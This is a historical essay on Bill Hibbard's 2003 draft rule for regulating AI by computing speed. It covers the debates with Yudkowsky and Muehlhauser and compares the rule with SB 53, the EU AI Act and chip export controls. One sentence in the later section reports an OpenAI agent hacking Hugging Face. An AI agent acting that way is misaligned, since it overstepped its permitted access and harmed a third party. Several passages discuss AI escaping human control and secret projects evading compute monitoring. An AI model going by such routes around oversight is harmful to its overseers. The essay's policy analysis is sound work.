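Goertzel's remark that the quarrel depended on the speed of takeoff was fair, because most of the safeguards Hibbard was exploring required a soft takeoff. In his answer of 26 May, Hibbard accepted that intelligence would eventually increase very fast, but expected a long warning first. He argued that a machine cannot reason well about horses until it has connected the word to how horses look, sound and smell, and he saw no research making real progress on this. Even after a breakthrough, he thought, machines would need long experience to acquire good judgement, as people do.

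*Soft-hard takeoff*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, suggests separating what happens before a takeoff from its speed once it starts. This distinction fits Hibbard's position well, because he can accept a sudden takeoff as long as lesser machines alarm the public early enough for governments to act.

Hibbard first answered the objection that officials are too stupid to understand AI designs. He noted that governments had employed the scientists of the Manhattan Project, and that designers would have to convince regulators that their machines were safe. Under a hard takeoff, such a review works only if approval comes before the machine runs. The regulators also have to be right the first time, whereas regulators of cars and medicines learn much from accidents.

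He answered the objection that regulation would slow honest projects and let outlaws win by arguing that it would slow outlaws too, because they would have to hide their computers and designers. He also imagined a huge federal project to build safe AI. The federal budget was then about $2.3 trillion a year, and world spending on information technology was about $3 trillion. He thought frightened voters might push Congress into spending on this scale. In a hard takeoff, voters may become frightened too late. But if the project already exists, a hard takeoff makes it more valuable, because the first project to succeed may be able to stop all the others.

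Legal scholars later disagreed about whether people could hide illegal AGI research. According to LessWrong's *Regulation and AI risk*, McGinnis argued in 2010 that people could do AGI research in a garage, unlike work on nuclear weapons, while Scherer argued in 2015 that the growing role of governments and large corporations might make AI possible to regulate. Hibbard's argument about $5 billion computers supports Scherer's position.

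An outlaw might also use AI to make self-copying nanomachines that destroy the world. Hibbard conceded this but pointed out that someone might do the same without AI. He put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation "close to 1.0" and thought regulation would raise the probability of a nanotechnology attack by much less than that. Much of his case depends on his estimate for unsafe AI, for which he offered no calculation. If the probability were 30 per cent, the side effects of regulation would matter much more.

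He called countries without regulation "a disturbing problem". He hoped that dictatorships would go on disappearing and that democracies, being richer, would build a safe AI first. Dictatorships would have taken decades to disappear, and the spread of democracy stalled within a few years. Democracies could still build a safe AI first in a hard takeoff, but they would have to win a race to do it.

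Finally, critics objected that machines would soon design successors too complex for any official to understand. Hibbard proposed that safe AIs design the next generation and check one another's work. This requires the first machine to remain understandable long enough for people to judge correctly that it is safe, which a hard takeoff may not allow.

Hibbard admitted that if the singularity came too quickly for the public to react, there was no point worrying about regulation, because "it will be too late". Yet he wanted to delay regulation until machines showed real intelligence. An agency that can assess designs takes years to build, so waiting for a breakthrough wastes much of the warning time he was counting on. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) advises governments to avoid overregulating in the short term while they build the capacity to regulate competently. Hibbard's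 timetable would have been better if it had included building that capacity during the wait.

### Whether to trust voters

By the end of May the argument had turned to democracy. On 29 May, in the message that contained his draft rule, Hibbard wrote that people resist changes others force on them, and that anyone who respected humanity enough to want a safe singularity for it should respect it enough to seek its consent. He thought the singularity would inherit the values of whichever institution created it, and that only a democratic government under pressure from an active public was likely to make it safe.

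Yudkowsky answered the same day that there is "no divine right of democracy". He said that elections do not make a legislature infallible, and he thought Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. Samantha Atkins, another member of SL4, had written a week earlier that most Americans believed in demons, could not find Iraq on a map and barely understood simple algebra. Hibbard thanked Yudkowsky for his honesty and said that everyone would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the Singularity Institute. In a note added to his original critique, he compared the institute's attitude to that of Marxists he had debated in the 1960s and 1970s, who also claimed to serve humanity while despising ordinary people.

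Nobody had suggested that voters review source code, which Atkins's examples would be a good reason to avoid. People who cannot find Iraq on a map can still say whether they want a machine to work for them or for its owner. Yudkowsky's complaint is harder to answer. Democracies cope with ignorance largely by voting out governments and repealing bad laws, but a superintelligence might not give people a chance to correct a mistake.

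But experts make mistakes too. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) described a "huge philosophical blunder" of his own. At sixteen, he believed that all he had to do to create a Friendly AI was build a powerful enough self-improving system and send it on its way. He did not acknowledge the problem until he was twenty, the age at which he founded the institute. An outside reviewer might have caught the error sooner.

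### Equality and the public movement

In July 2005, Hibbard gave his political case a fuller theory in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005). He described ethics as a social contract, a set of rules that people accept so they can live together. He thought it had gradually moved towards equality, as most countries ended slavery, replaced monarchies with democracies and set up public schools. He attributed this partly to human social instincts and partly to people's roughly equal intelligence. Even the chess champion Garry Kasparov differed from other people mainly in skills that computers had already matched, while computers were still far from matching the abilities Kasparov shared with everyone. Very intelligent machines would end that rough equality, but designers could choose the machines' motives, which nobody could do for human beings.

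History supports only part of this. People were also roughly equal in intelligence under the pharaohs, so equal intelligence does not by itself produce equal rights. Hibbard's argument about what rulers need from their subjects was stronger. He warned that intelligent weapons could let a small group rule without the cooperation of citizen soldiers. He also expected machines eventually to do every job better and more cheaply than people, which would take away workers' power to strike. The US military was then spending an estimated $127 billion on Future Combat Systems, a project to automate and network the battlefield.

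He expected democracies to handle these questions reasonably well once voters cared about them, but thought lobbyists usually decided matters that the public ignored. He therefore considered public education and a broad movement for regulation essential. To give outlaws less chance of winning, he wanted governments to fund research by the projects they regulated and to extend both the rules and the benefits to other countries by treaty. He also argued that regulated superintelligences would be good at detecting outlaw technology, so developing them was safer than waiting to be surprised by someone else.

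Hibbard saw the American pension system as a way to raise the subject immediately. The Social Security trustees, who made projections 75 years ahead, expected annual productivity growth to fall to 1.6 per cent by 2013 and stay there until 2079, and the trust fund to run out by 2041. If intelligent machines arrived during that period, productivity would rise enormously and most people would have no work. Moravec had suggested gradually lowering the retirement age to birth. Hibbard noted that nobody in the pension debate mentioned machine intelligence, perhaps because politicians feared ridicule.

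In the paper, Hibbard now wanted machines to concentrate on the least happy people, and to count the dead as maximally unhappy so that killing someone could never improve the score. But if the score depended only on whoever was worst off, the first death would keep it at the minimum for ever, whatever the machine did for the living. Hibbard saw a similar problem with living people whom nothing could console, and said that the rule should not lead machines to neglect everyone else. He did not say how to prevent this, and used such cases to show that voters would ultimately have to settle ethical questions about machines through a political process.

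He was more worried about timing than he had been in 2003. He wrote that if the singularity came soon after intelligent machines began to affect the public, the people who controlled the machines might control the world before voters could agree on a policy. He still hoped for delays, because complex technologies run into unforeseen problems and a machine would need long, visible contact with people to learn about the world.

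### Whether a fair design makes politics unnecessary

Yudkowsky had meanwhile tried to design a machine that would be fair to everyone, no matter who built it. In June 2004, he announced the essay *Collective Volition* in *Update to Friendly AI theory* (Yudkowsky, 2004). The essay became *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He joked that if he heard no objections before the singularity, he would assume "the entire human species is okay with this".

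The machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, rather than obey its programmers' morals. It would then rewrite its program according to those wishes, or shut itself down if people would want that. Yudkowsky wrote that the programmers were "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no larger vote than anyone else. The method answers part of Hibbard's complaint, because a builder who uses it honestly gives up the power to choose the machine's values. But it doesn't give a builder who wants that power any reason to use the method.

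Hibbard (2005) pressed this point in December in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*. He accepted that the new theory had removed the undefined words, but objected that Yudkowsky still advised people to stay out of politics, so the plan could work only if the institute built AI before anyone else. Hibbard found that hard to imagine when the institute's competitors included Google, IBM, Microsoft and the US Department of Defense. Yudkowsky had also allowed that the machine might fail to find a reliable common will and decline to create a superintelligence. Hibbard asked how this would stop other people from creating one by another method.

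Hibbard predicted that even if the institute came first, the US government would take over its project and threaten the staff with prison if they continued or publicised the work. He cited George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee who had filed a patent application for an encryption device in 1977 and received a secrecy order. The example is less alarming than he made it sound, because officials withdrew the order within months after protests, and Hibbard himself noted that researchers later published a great deal of work on cryptography. It also points to a difficulty in his plan, since he wanted AI to be regulated by the same government he expected to seize it for military purposes. He relied on the public movement to make regulation prevail over military use.

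Some of his other objections were technical. He opposed computing humanity's wishes once and treating the result as final, and preferred a machine that kept learning from people. He also argued that Gödel's incompleteness theorem threatened the institute's plan to prove mathematically that an AI's goal would never change. The theorem shows that any consistent mathematical system rich enough to include arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. But the statement that an AI's goal will never change need not be one of them, and engineers can choose a design whose properties they can prove.

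### Technical risk and political risk

Hibbard stated the disagreement most clearly in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012), an exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director. He distinguished the technical risk, that AI escapes all human control, from the political risk, that it lets a small group dominate everyone else. He worried more about a machine that accurately knew the values of its "wealthy and powerful human masters" than about one that killed everyone because it could not learn human values. He thought many AI experts dismissed the dangers because they considered only loss of control, which they did not take seriously.

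Muehlhauser conceded much more than Yudkowsky had in 2003. He called the political problem "a Very Hard Problem" and said he was not sure whether the technical one was harder. But he denied that the technical risk was small. Hibbard had argued that a machine clever enough to threaten humanity would be clever enough to learn what people value. Muehlhauser replied that "capability does not imply motivation", meaning that a machine could understand what people value without caring about it.

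If this reply is right, the political risk is also limited, because a company that cannot make a machine care about humanity may also be unable to make it care about shareholders. The political danger is greatest if selfish people solve the technical problem. Muehlhauser said he was very worried about machines designed to serve a narrow group, and just as worried about well-meaning builders who did not take unintended consequences seriously.

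One reader of the dialogue commented that even a superintelligence serving only a small club might be tolerable. If the club gave just 0.001 per cent of its resources to what everyone else cared about, the result would be 100,000 times worse than a fair machine, but the reader called that difference negligible next to the one between a Friendly AI and an unfriendly one. The reader also thought such a club unlikely, because people would rather fund and join a project that was fair to all. Another reader suggested testing that argument by replacing "AI project" with "company". The 0.001 per cent figure also assumes that the club is mildly generous, because people with no power over the machine could not insist on even that much.

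Muehlhauser was also unsure how much educating the public would help. He doubted the masses could make wise decisions with such complex information, and added that experts might reason just as badly. Hibbard agreed that this lack of wisdom was frustrating, but pointed to the successes of the environmental, consumer safety, civil rights and arms control movements. He hoped a movement on AI could grow out of existing concerns about privacy and about workers whose skills automation had made obsolete.

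Hibbard also argued that Muehlhauser's own programme would require political action. Muehlhauser wanted to speed up safety research and slow down work on AI's capabilities, and Hibbard said that doing so worldwide would take intense political effort. Even after someone discovered how to build a safe AI, he said, governments would have to make other designers use the discovery. He thought it was impossible to slow down capabilities work anyway, because companies, investors, politicians, armies and medical researchers all had strong reasons to want more capable machines.

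Muehlhauser thought slowing AGI research would be very difficult but possible. He argued that a few people were doing the most promising work, and that persuading some of them to stop might delay key insights by years or decades, much as general relativity might have come decades later without Einstein. He cited Joseph Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience. He also suggested that governments treat superintelligence as a weapon of mass destruction, but warned that this might start an arms race.

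## Hibbard's draft regulation of May 2003

On 26 May 2003, during the argument on SL4, Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to propose one specific regulation, detailed enough to enforce, that Hibbard believed would make a safe singularity more likely "if the government attempted to enforce it". Yudkowsky said every previous advocate of AI regulation had failed this challenge. He wrote that calling for regulation was easy, but that he had never heard anyone call for a particular one.

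Hibbard answered three days later with a draft rule and two plans for enforcing it. He tied the rule to a machine's computing power, about twenty years before governments began to do the same. He had no practical experience of politics, regulation, security or law enforcement, and he expected professionals to improve on his ideas. He also pointed out that his case for regulation came from the danger of unregulated AI, so it did not depend on his getting the details right.

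### The text of the rule

The draft covers any "artifact" that learns and can perform at least N mathematical operations per second. Such a machine must have human happiness as its "only initial reinforcement value", meaning the only reward its makers build in. Hibbard guessed from expert opinions that N might be 10¹⁵, or a million billion. He wanted N to be high enough to exempt ordinary heavy computing, but low enough that no machine below it could be much more intelligent than a person.

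He did not explain how the experts had reached their figures. One simple way to reach 10¹⁵ is to estimate how many operations the human brain performs each second. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses (the connections between nerve cells), according to Hibbard's magazine column *Should Standard Oil Own the Roads?* (2003). If each synapse passes on ten signals a second and each signal counts as one operation, the total is 10¹⁵ operations a second. If each signal takes ten operations to imitate, the total is 10¹⁶. Both totals estimate how much work a brain does, and a well-designed program might need much less.

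Under the draft, a machine learns if its responses to inputs change over time. Most weather models apply the same equations every day, so they are exempt at any speed. But a spam filter that adapts to the messages its user deletes counts as a learning machine. Hibbard expected some harmless learning programs to need more than N operations per second, and wanted to exempt these "mundane" applications case by case, after an inspector had verified how their owners were using them. Courts would settle disputes with the help of expert witnesses.

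This definition fits modern AI awkwardly. Companies usually train a language model for months, then fix its internal numbers and sell access to it, so a lawyer could argue that the finished model no longer learns. The rule would still cover the computers that trained the model, but perhaps not someone who stole a copy and ran it elsewhere.

The draft defines happiness using the recogniser from Hibbard's book and has behaviour experts train it. Yudkowsky objected the same day that drugs or tiny mannequins could satisfy this definition, which began a long dispute. The recogniser does have an advantage for regulators, because an inspector can test it on people who were not in its training data. Hibbard had already rejected "universal altruism" as an alternative, partly because people can define it only in words, and a machine has to learn a great deal before it can understand those words.

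The word "initial" allows for values that the machine develops later as a means to human happiness. Read literally, it also allows a company to start a machine with human happiness as its value and add a reward for profit a month later. Hibbard clearly did not intend this, because his book called for hard-wired values, but a real statute would have to close this loophole.

Yudkowsky's reply focused on whether the rule would be safe, rather than whether it was specific enough to enforce. His remark about prohibiting Hibbard's reinforcement design came close to meeting his own challenge. Hibbard retorted that prohibiting reinforcement learning would ensure safety "by eliminating intelligence". Hibbard (2006) returned the challenge in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He asked whether the Singularity Institute meant to build AI first and take over the world before governments could react and,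 if not, how anyone would enforce Yudkowsky's design without government.

### One government project, or several licensed ones

Hibbard called enforcement "a hard problem", but one made easier because governments would have to enforce the rule only until the singularity, when safe superintelligent machines would take over the job. He expected the singularity to be decades away, so governments could still have to enforce the rule for a very long time.

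In the strict version of his plan, the government would run a single project to build safe AI and forbid everyone else to develop learning machines above N, apart from the mundane exemptions. He modeled this project on the Manhattan Project, in which private contractors had worked on a weapon that only the government could own. The AI project could employ people from private companies and develop competing designs side by side, as the wartime project had done with its two types of atomic bomb. The National Academies of Engineering and Science would oversee a review of every design. Hibbard thought the project's huge resources would attract talented designers who might otherwise join an illegal project.

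The looser version would also license private projects. Inspectors would work inside their design teams, and the designers would have to convince the inspectors that their machines complied. This is demanding because doubt counts against the company, but the designers have to prove only that they followed the rule. If an inspector confirms that happiness is a machine's only reward and still thinks the machine is dangerous, the draft provides no grounds for refusing it.

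The choice between the versions depends on which danger seems worse. A single project is easier to watch and has no commercial rivals to race against, but it gives one government sole possession of the most powerful machines in the country. Licensing spreads that power among several owners, but it also means more sites to inspect and more people who could leak a design. Hibbard did not say which version he preferred.

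### Chips, computing centres and informers

Computing chips are widely available, but few factories make them, so Hibbard proposed to start with the factories. Every chip above a certain speed would contain a device that detected when it was working with many others on a tightly coupled problem, meaning one where the chips constantly depend on each other's results. The chips would stop working without an inspection certificate.

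Hibbard set the chip's speed limit at N/M, where M was 1,000 or 10,000. These values give limits of 10¹² and 10¹¹ operations per second, so reaching N takes 1,000 or 10,000 chips running at the limit. The larger M makes an illegal machine harder to assemble, but puts the device into many more ordinary computers.

A stricter alternative was to ban open sales of chips above the limit and supply them only to certified, inspected server centres. Hibbard thought people needed powerful local computers mainly for pictures and sound, and that 10¹² operations per second would be plenty. He added that experts expected the chip technology of the time to stop improving at about that speed. Since most computing was already moving to central sites, he expected the restriction to distort the market only moderately.

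Hibbard took the idea from TCPA, an industry plan to build copyright protection into computers, which he opposed. In his column he had compared TCPA to the chips that science-fiction dictators implant in everyone's head. He argued that nobody could fully prevent illegal copying without controlling everything people say and hear online, and that such controls give institutions power over individuals. His own version is much narrower, because it would not control what people say and the owner of a single computer would never notice it. But whoever issued the certificates could switch off any large cluster of fast chips, including a political opponent's, and the draft contains no safeguard against this.

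Hibbard also expected illegal projects to be conspicuous. He thought it overwhelmingly probable that machine intelligence would first appear in a large facility. As an example, he linked to a photograph on the website of Japan's Earth Simulator, then the fastest computer in the world, which could perform 4×10¹³ operations per second. He argued that such facilities use enormous resources and employ many people, some of whom take bribes or fall out with their colleagues, so police could recruit informers if they were neither corrupt nor lazy. He relied on a public movement to keep the police aggressive.

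For other countries, he suggested treaties like those that control certain weapons, with international bodies modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The treaties would prohibit any military use of learning machines above N. This ban was stricter than his 2002 paper, which had let armed forces use loving machines for management and medical care. It would also be hard to verify, because inspectors can weigh uranium and count computers but cannot tell by looking at a computer whether it is planning hospital deliveries or an invasion.

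### The contingencies he could not cover

Hibbard listed three "wild cards" that could upset his plan. First, quantum computing or some other new technology might let anyone with $100 million make devices capable of 10³⁰ operations per second. Second, Novamente, Goertzel's AI project, might achieve human-level intelligence with only 10¹¹ operations per second. Third, Saddam Hussein, who had lost power the month before, might use four lorry-loads of $100 bills to buy a million PlayStation 2 consoles, hire brilliant designers and start an unsafe singularity in a remote province of Kazakhstan.

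The joke about Saddam points to a real weakness in the chip controls. Sony rated the PlayStation 2 at 6.2 billion operations per second, so a million of them could in theory perform 6.2×10¹⁵, about six times N. But each console is about 160 times slower than the chip limit of 10¹² and 16 times slower than the stricter limit of 10¹¹, so none would contain the detection device. The authorities would have to notice the purchase, the electricity use or the designers instead.

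The Novamente example is more serious, because the rule would not apply at all. A machine that needs only 10¹¹ operations per second is a factor of 10,000 below N, so its owner could legally give it any reward. Lowering N to cover it would also bring a vast number of ordinary computers under the law.

Hibbard conceded that no plan could meet every contingency and said strategy would have to adapt. He also warned that the singularity could lead to violence between people. If an AI grew quickly but did not eliminate governments at once, a frightened public might push those governments into what he called a "national security war over AI".

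### What the rule would catch today

In 2003 the rule would have covered no existing computer, because even the Earth Simulator ran at a twenty-fifth of N. IBM's Roadrunner, a supercomputer at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, passed N, 10¹⁵ operations per second, in 2008, but it mostly ran physics simulations of the kind Hibbard exempted. A single chip can now reach N. Nvidia rates its H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, at 989 trillion operations per second.

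| Machine | Operations per second (maker's peak figure, except for the chip limit) | Compared with N |
|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 2 (2000) | 6.2×10⁹ | 1/160,000 |
| Hibbard's chip limit, with M = 1,000 | 10¹² | 1/1,000 |
| PlayStation 5 (2020) | 1.03×10¹³ | about 1/100 |
| Earth Simulator (2002) | 4×10¹³ | 1/25 |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 9.89×10¹⁴ | about 1 |
| 25,000 Nvidia H100s | 2.5×10¹⁹ | about 25,000 |

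These figures are only roughly comparable, because the machines work with numbers of different precision. The H100's 989 trillion operations use 16-bit numbers, which are much coarser than those the Earth Simulator used for climate models. At that speed the chip falls just short of N and is not covered by the rule. With still coarser 8-bit numbers, it runs twice as fast and is covered. Hibbard never defined a "mathematical operation", so whether the chip was legal could depend on which of the maker's listed speeds a court used.

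However a court settled that, the rule would now apply to practically every organisation that trains AI. A hospital with two H100s for reading scans would have to apply for an exemption, as would a university department. The limit of 10¹² on open sales would be even more disruptive, since a PlayStation 5 exceeds it tenfold. Officials would spend most of their time granting exemptions, and their judgement of what counts as "mundane" would matter more than the value of N.

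The leading companies are far above the threshold. In a comment on the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic had trained some of its Claude Opus models with the equivalent of about 25,000 H100s. A threshold that covers both such a cluster and a hospital's small server does little to help inspectors decide where to look first.

### Speed and training totals

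Recent laws also use computing power to decide which AI developers to regulate, but they count the total operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and includes later fine-tuning in the total, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

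A machine running at N would take about 3,170 years to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and about 317 years to reach the EU's. A cluster of 25,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed would perform about 10¹⁹ operations per second and reach 10²⁶ in 116 days. For a training run of that length, California's threshold corresponds to a speed of 10,000 times N, and the EU's to 1,000 times N.

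Hibbard's choice of speed made sense for the machine he imagined, which would keep learning from people as long as it ran and so would never have a final total of training computation. An inspector can also read speed from the hardware before anyone switches the machine on, whereas a developer can disguise a training total by splitting the work or keeping poor records. But a total is more informative about the model itself, and using it avoids regulating a hospital just because it owns two fast chips.

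SB 53 also limits its scope by company size. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. That spares small companies the paperwork, but a finding in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) states that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and require further legislation. The law has the state's Department of Technology review its scope every year, whereas Hibbard's N was fixed.

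These laws are still developing. New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In November 2026, California's governor announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight. The EU amended its Act in 2026, and the Act will not take full effect until 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updates. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

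Hibbard's chip limit has a counterpart in American export controls. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to send the fastest AI chips to China. Part of its test multiplied a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number, with a threshold of 4,800. For 16-bit numbers this is 3×10¹⁴ operations per second, 300 times Hibbard's limit of 10¹². Including the bits largely solves the problem of precision, which his draft overlooked. But export controls affect only foreign buyers, and Hibbard wanted to know who was assembling large machines at home. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in 2025, came somewhat closer to his certificates by proposing that exported chips verify their location, though location does not show what a chip is computing.

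### The same ability from fewer operations

Any fixed threshold weakens as programmers find ways to get the same ability from less computing. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a reduction in the training computation needed to reach a given level of capability. If a model takes 3×10²⁶ operations to train and new methods make training three times as efficient, a developer can build an equally capable model with 10²⁶. SB 53 would not cover the second model, because it applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

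This is already a practical problem. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the article, he also thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ operations.

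Anthropic's strongest models may well be above the line, since, as Nesov pointed out, the disclosure covers "most" of the year's models. Computing power still matters a great deal to AI companies, which need it for experiments and for generating training data as well as for the final run. A regulator who looks only at the final run misses much of this use.

Anthropic has argued for a lower threshold since June 2026. Its cofounder Sam McCandlish said that relying on 10²⁶ alone would miss some capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), another Chinese report. In July, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and McCandlish said the incident fell outside regulation because of the reliance on that number. Anthropic wants to set the line for large developers at 10²⁵. McCandlish expected this to affect Anthropic more than most companies,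 because he believed it trained its models more efficiently.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a cutoff of 10²⁵ FLOPs could burden smaller developers and help their richer rivals. He put leading models at about 10²⁷, a hundred times higher, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). That figure is a poor guide to Anthropic's models, given what the company disclosed four days later. The concern about small companies is reasonable, but a revenue test like California's would address most of it.

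Lowering the threshold also helps only for a limited time. Nesov estimated that methods new in 2026 had cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold. If that happened every year, a tenfold reduction in the threshold would offset only about two years of progress. Lawmakers would then have to lower it again, and each reduction would cover more projects that pose no danger.

Measuring the model instead of the computer avoids this problem but creates others. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan objected that this ignores what a model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on Anthropic's version of a general capability index (137 against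 149). A limit between the two losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 was more capable.

Cheaper training also weakens the assumption that illegal projects will be conspicuous. backslashN worried that international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters would fail if dangerous models could be trained on smaller, unmonitored ones. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than planners had assumed, and that a pause in AI development therefore could not last as long. Hibbard had treated unexpectedly efficient AI as one unpredictable factor among several. It now looks like normal progress, so a threshold needs regular revision.

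### What Hibbard foresaw and what he got wrong

Hibbard was right that the most capable AI would come from rich organisations with huge computing centres, which governments could regulate. He also saw that chip production was concentrated enough to control. His main technical mistake was to expect chips to stop improving at about 10¹² operations per second.

His idea of placing inspectors inside design teams, with the power to withhold approval until the designers convinced them, has also returned in a weaker form. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announced a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, who would verify safety practices and report incidents. They would have access comparable to that of the company's internal risk assessors. But a company that invites evaluators can set terms that a regulator would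 refuse. The evaluation group METR assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk.

Public inspectors have more authority but are few. The European Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission gained its new powers, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Hibbard wanted inspectors inside every licensed project. With N at 10¹⁵, thousands of projects would have to be licensed or exempted, so his plan needed either a much larger agency or a much higher threshold.

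In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest that AI companies regularly disclose how much computing power they devote to serving customers, improving their models and other work, and that an independent auditor check the figures. Because the disclosures would cover all of a company's computing, they would reveal experiments that a limit on a single training run misses. The proposal resembles Hibbard's certified server centres, except that the auditor would check what the computers are used for as well as who owns them.

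The requirement for a single reward fits modern AI least well. In 2003, critics told Hibbard that some AI designs did not depend on rewards. He answered that intelligence was fundamentally reinforcement learning, however different a design might look. Modern language models first learn by predicting text, and a rule about rewards does not clearly apply to that stage. Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach them to write code, solve scientific problems and behave well. In that stage, a model may earn reward because its program runs correctly, whether or not this makes anyone happier, which Hibbard's rule would forbid.

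Hibbard wanted the law to specify what companies should reward in their AI systems, which neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act does. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management while government bodies verify their claims. The EU goes further by requiring providers of the most advanced models to address particular dangers, including loss of human control, as Xinhua reported in *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Providers still choose how to do so.

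## Other proposals for public oversight, 2000–2012

Most other proposals for public control of advanced AI in these years were less specific than Hibbard's. None included a trigger as exact as his limit on computing speed, and several were vague on the details, as LessWrong's entry on the subject notes. But they addressed some problems he had passed over, such as how to inspect a rival country's laboratories without learning its secrets.

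### James Hughes and global inspection

James Hughes, who taught public policy at Trinity College in Connecticut, argued in 2001 that governments should control AGI in the same way as earlier technologies. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, he wanted state agencies to do this and to cooperate globally. Hughes set out the plan at length in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (2007).

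He shared Joy's fears but thought relinquishment would never happen. No ban on a whole field of nuclear or biological technology had ever been politically feasible, because these fields also have peaceful uses. The little progress he saw came from bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency. He also thought a ban would block research on defences, and that giving up new technology might be riskier than developing it, since people may need it for protection from epidemics and asteroids.

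Hughes wanted treaties that would set up agencies to watch for dangerous work, with penalties ranging from economic sanctions to military force. He thought inspecting buildings would be useless for AI, because the idea of a "facility" was "completely irrelevant" there. He wanted groups that fight computer viruses to work with police and cyberwarfare agencies to look for "self-willed information architectures" across the whole network. He thought a mind might emerge by itself from the complexity of the Internet, which he believed already matched that of a human brain. Companies instead built advanced AI deliberately, in the kind of large computing centre that Hibbard had wanted to watch.

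Hughes was more realistic about governments. The United States and Russia had both refused "anytime, anywhere" inspections of their nuclear sites in the 1990s, and the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. In 2001 the Bush administration rejected a draft agreement to add inspections to that convention. Hughes wrote mistakenly that it had withdrawn from the convention, but the rejection supports his point just as well. He hoped a global movement would force states and companies to give way. Unlike Hibbard, who wanted to wait for real machine intelligence, Hughes insisted that the agencies be in place before the threat appeared.

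### Superhuman AI in a nanotechnology bill

The congressional testimony that people on SL4 discussed in spring 2003 almost certainly came from a House Committee on Science hearing on nanotechnology, held on 9 April. Sherwood Boehlert chaired it, according to the transcript, *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003). Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, brought up AI in his five minutes of questions. He was only a member of the committee, although Hibbard called it "Sherman's committee".

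He called intelligence "the most explosive thing in the universe", because it had given people nuclear fusion. He added that less than a decade had passed between Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt about atomic bombs and the need for a system to stop them spreading. Building that system took much longer. Einstein wrote the letter in 1939, the International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970.

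Sherman then asked each witness how long nanotechnology would take to produce an intelligence beyond any human's. Kurzweil said 26 years, or 2029. Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Rice University, said 45. Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, said 25 to 30, and was surprised that the question had come up. The political scientist Langdon Winner hoped it would never happen. He asked why public money should help to produce "an eventual race of post-humans", and expected the public to be profoundly distressed when people found out. Kurzweil replied that the technology would enhance the human species instead of replacing it, and that some people with Parkinson's disease already had computers in their brains.

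Nobody in this exchange proposed a rule for AI research, though this may be the testimony that upset people on SL4. Earlier in the hearing, even the idea of advisory panels had annoyed Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, who said that bureaucracy turned "pure energy into solid waste". Kurzweil told him that he shared the concern about undue regulation but thought open debate would help.

Sherman and Chris Bell, a Texas Democrat, wanted the committee's nanotechnology bill to reserve 5 per cent of the research money for ethical and social questions, the same share as in the Human Genome Project. The committee voted this down, according to The Hill's *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003). It accepted an amendment from Sherman that extended research on these questions to "nonhuman intelligence", according to Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers,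 moves on to full House*.

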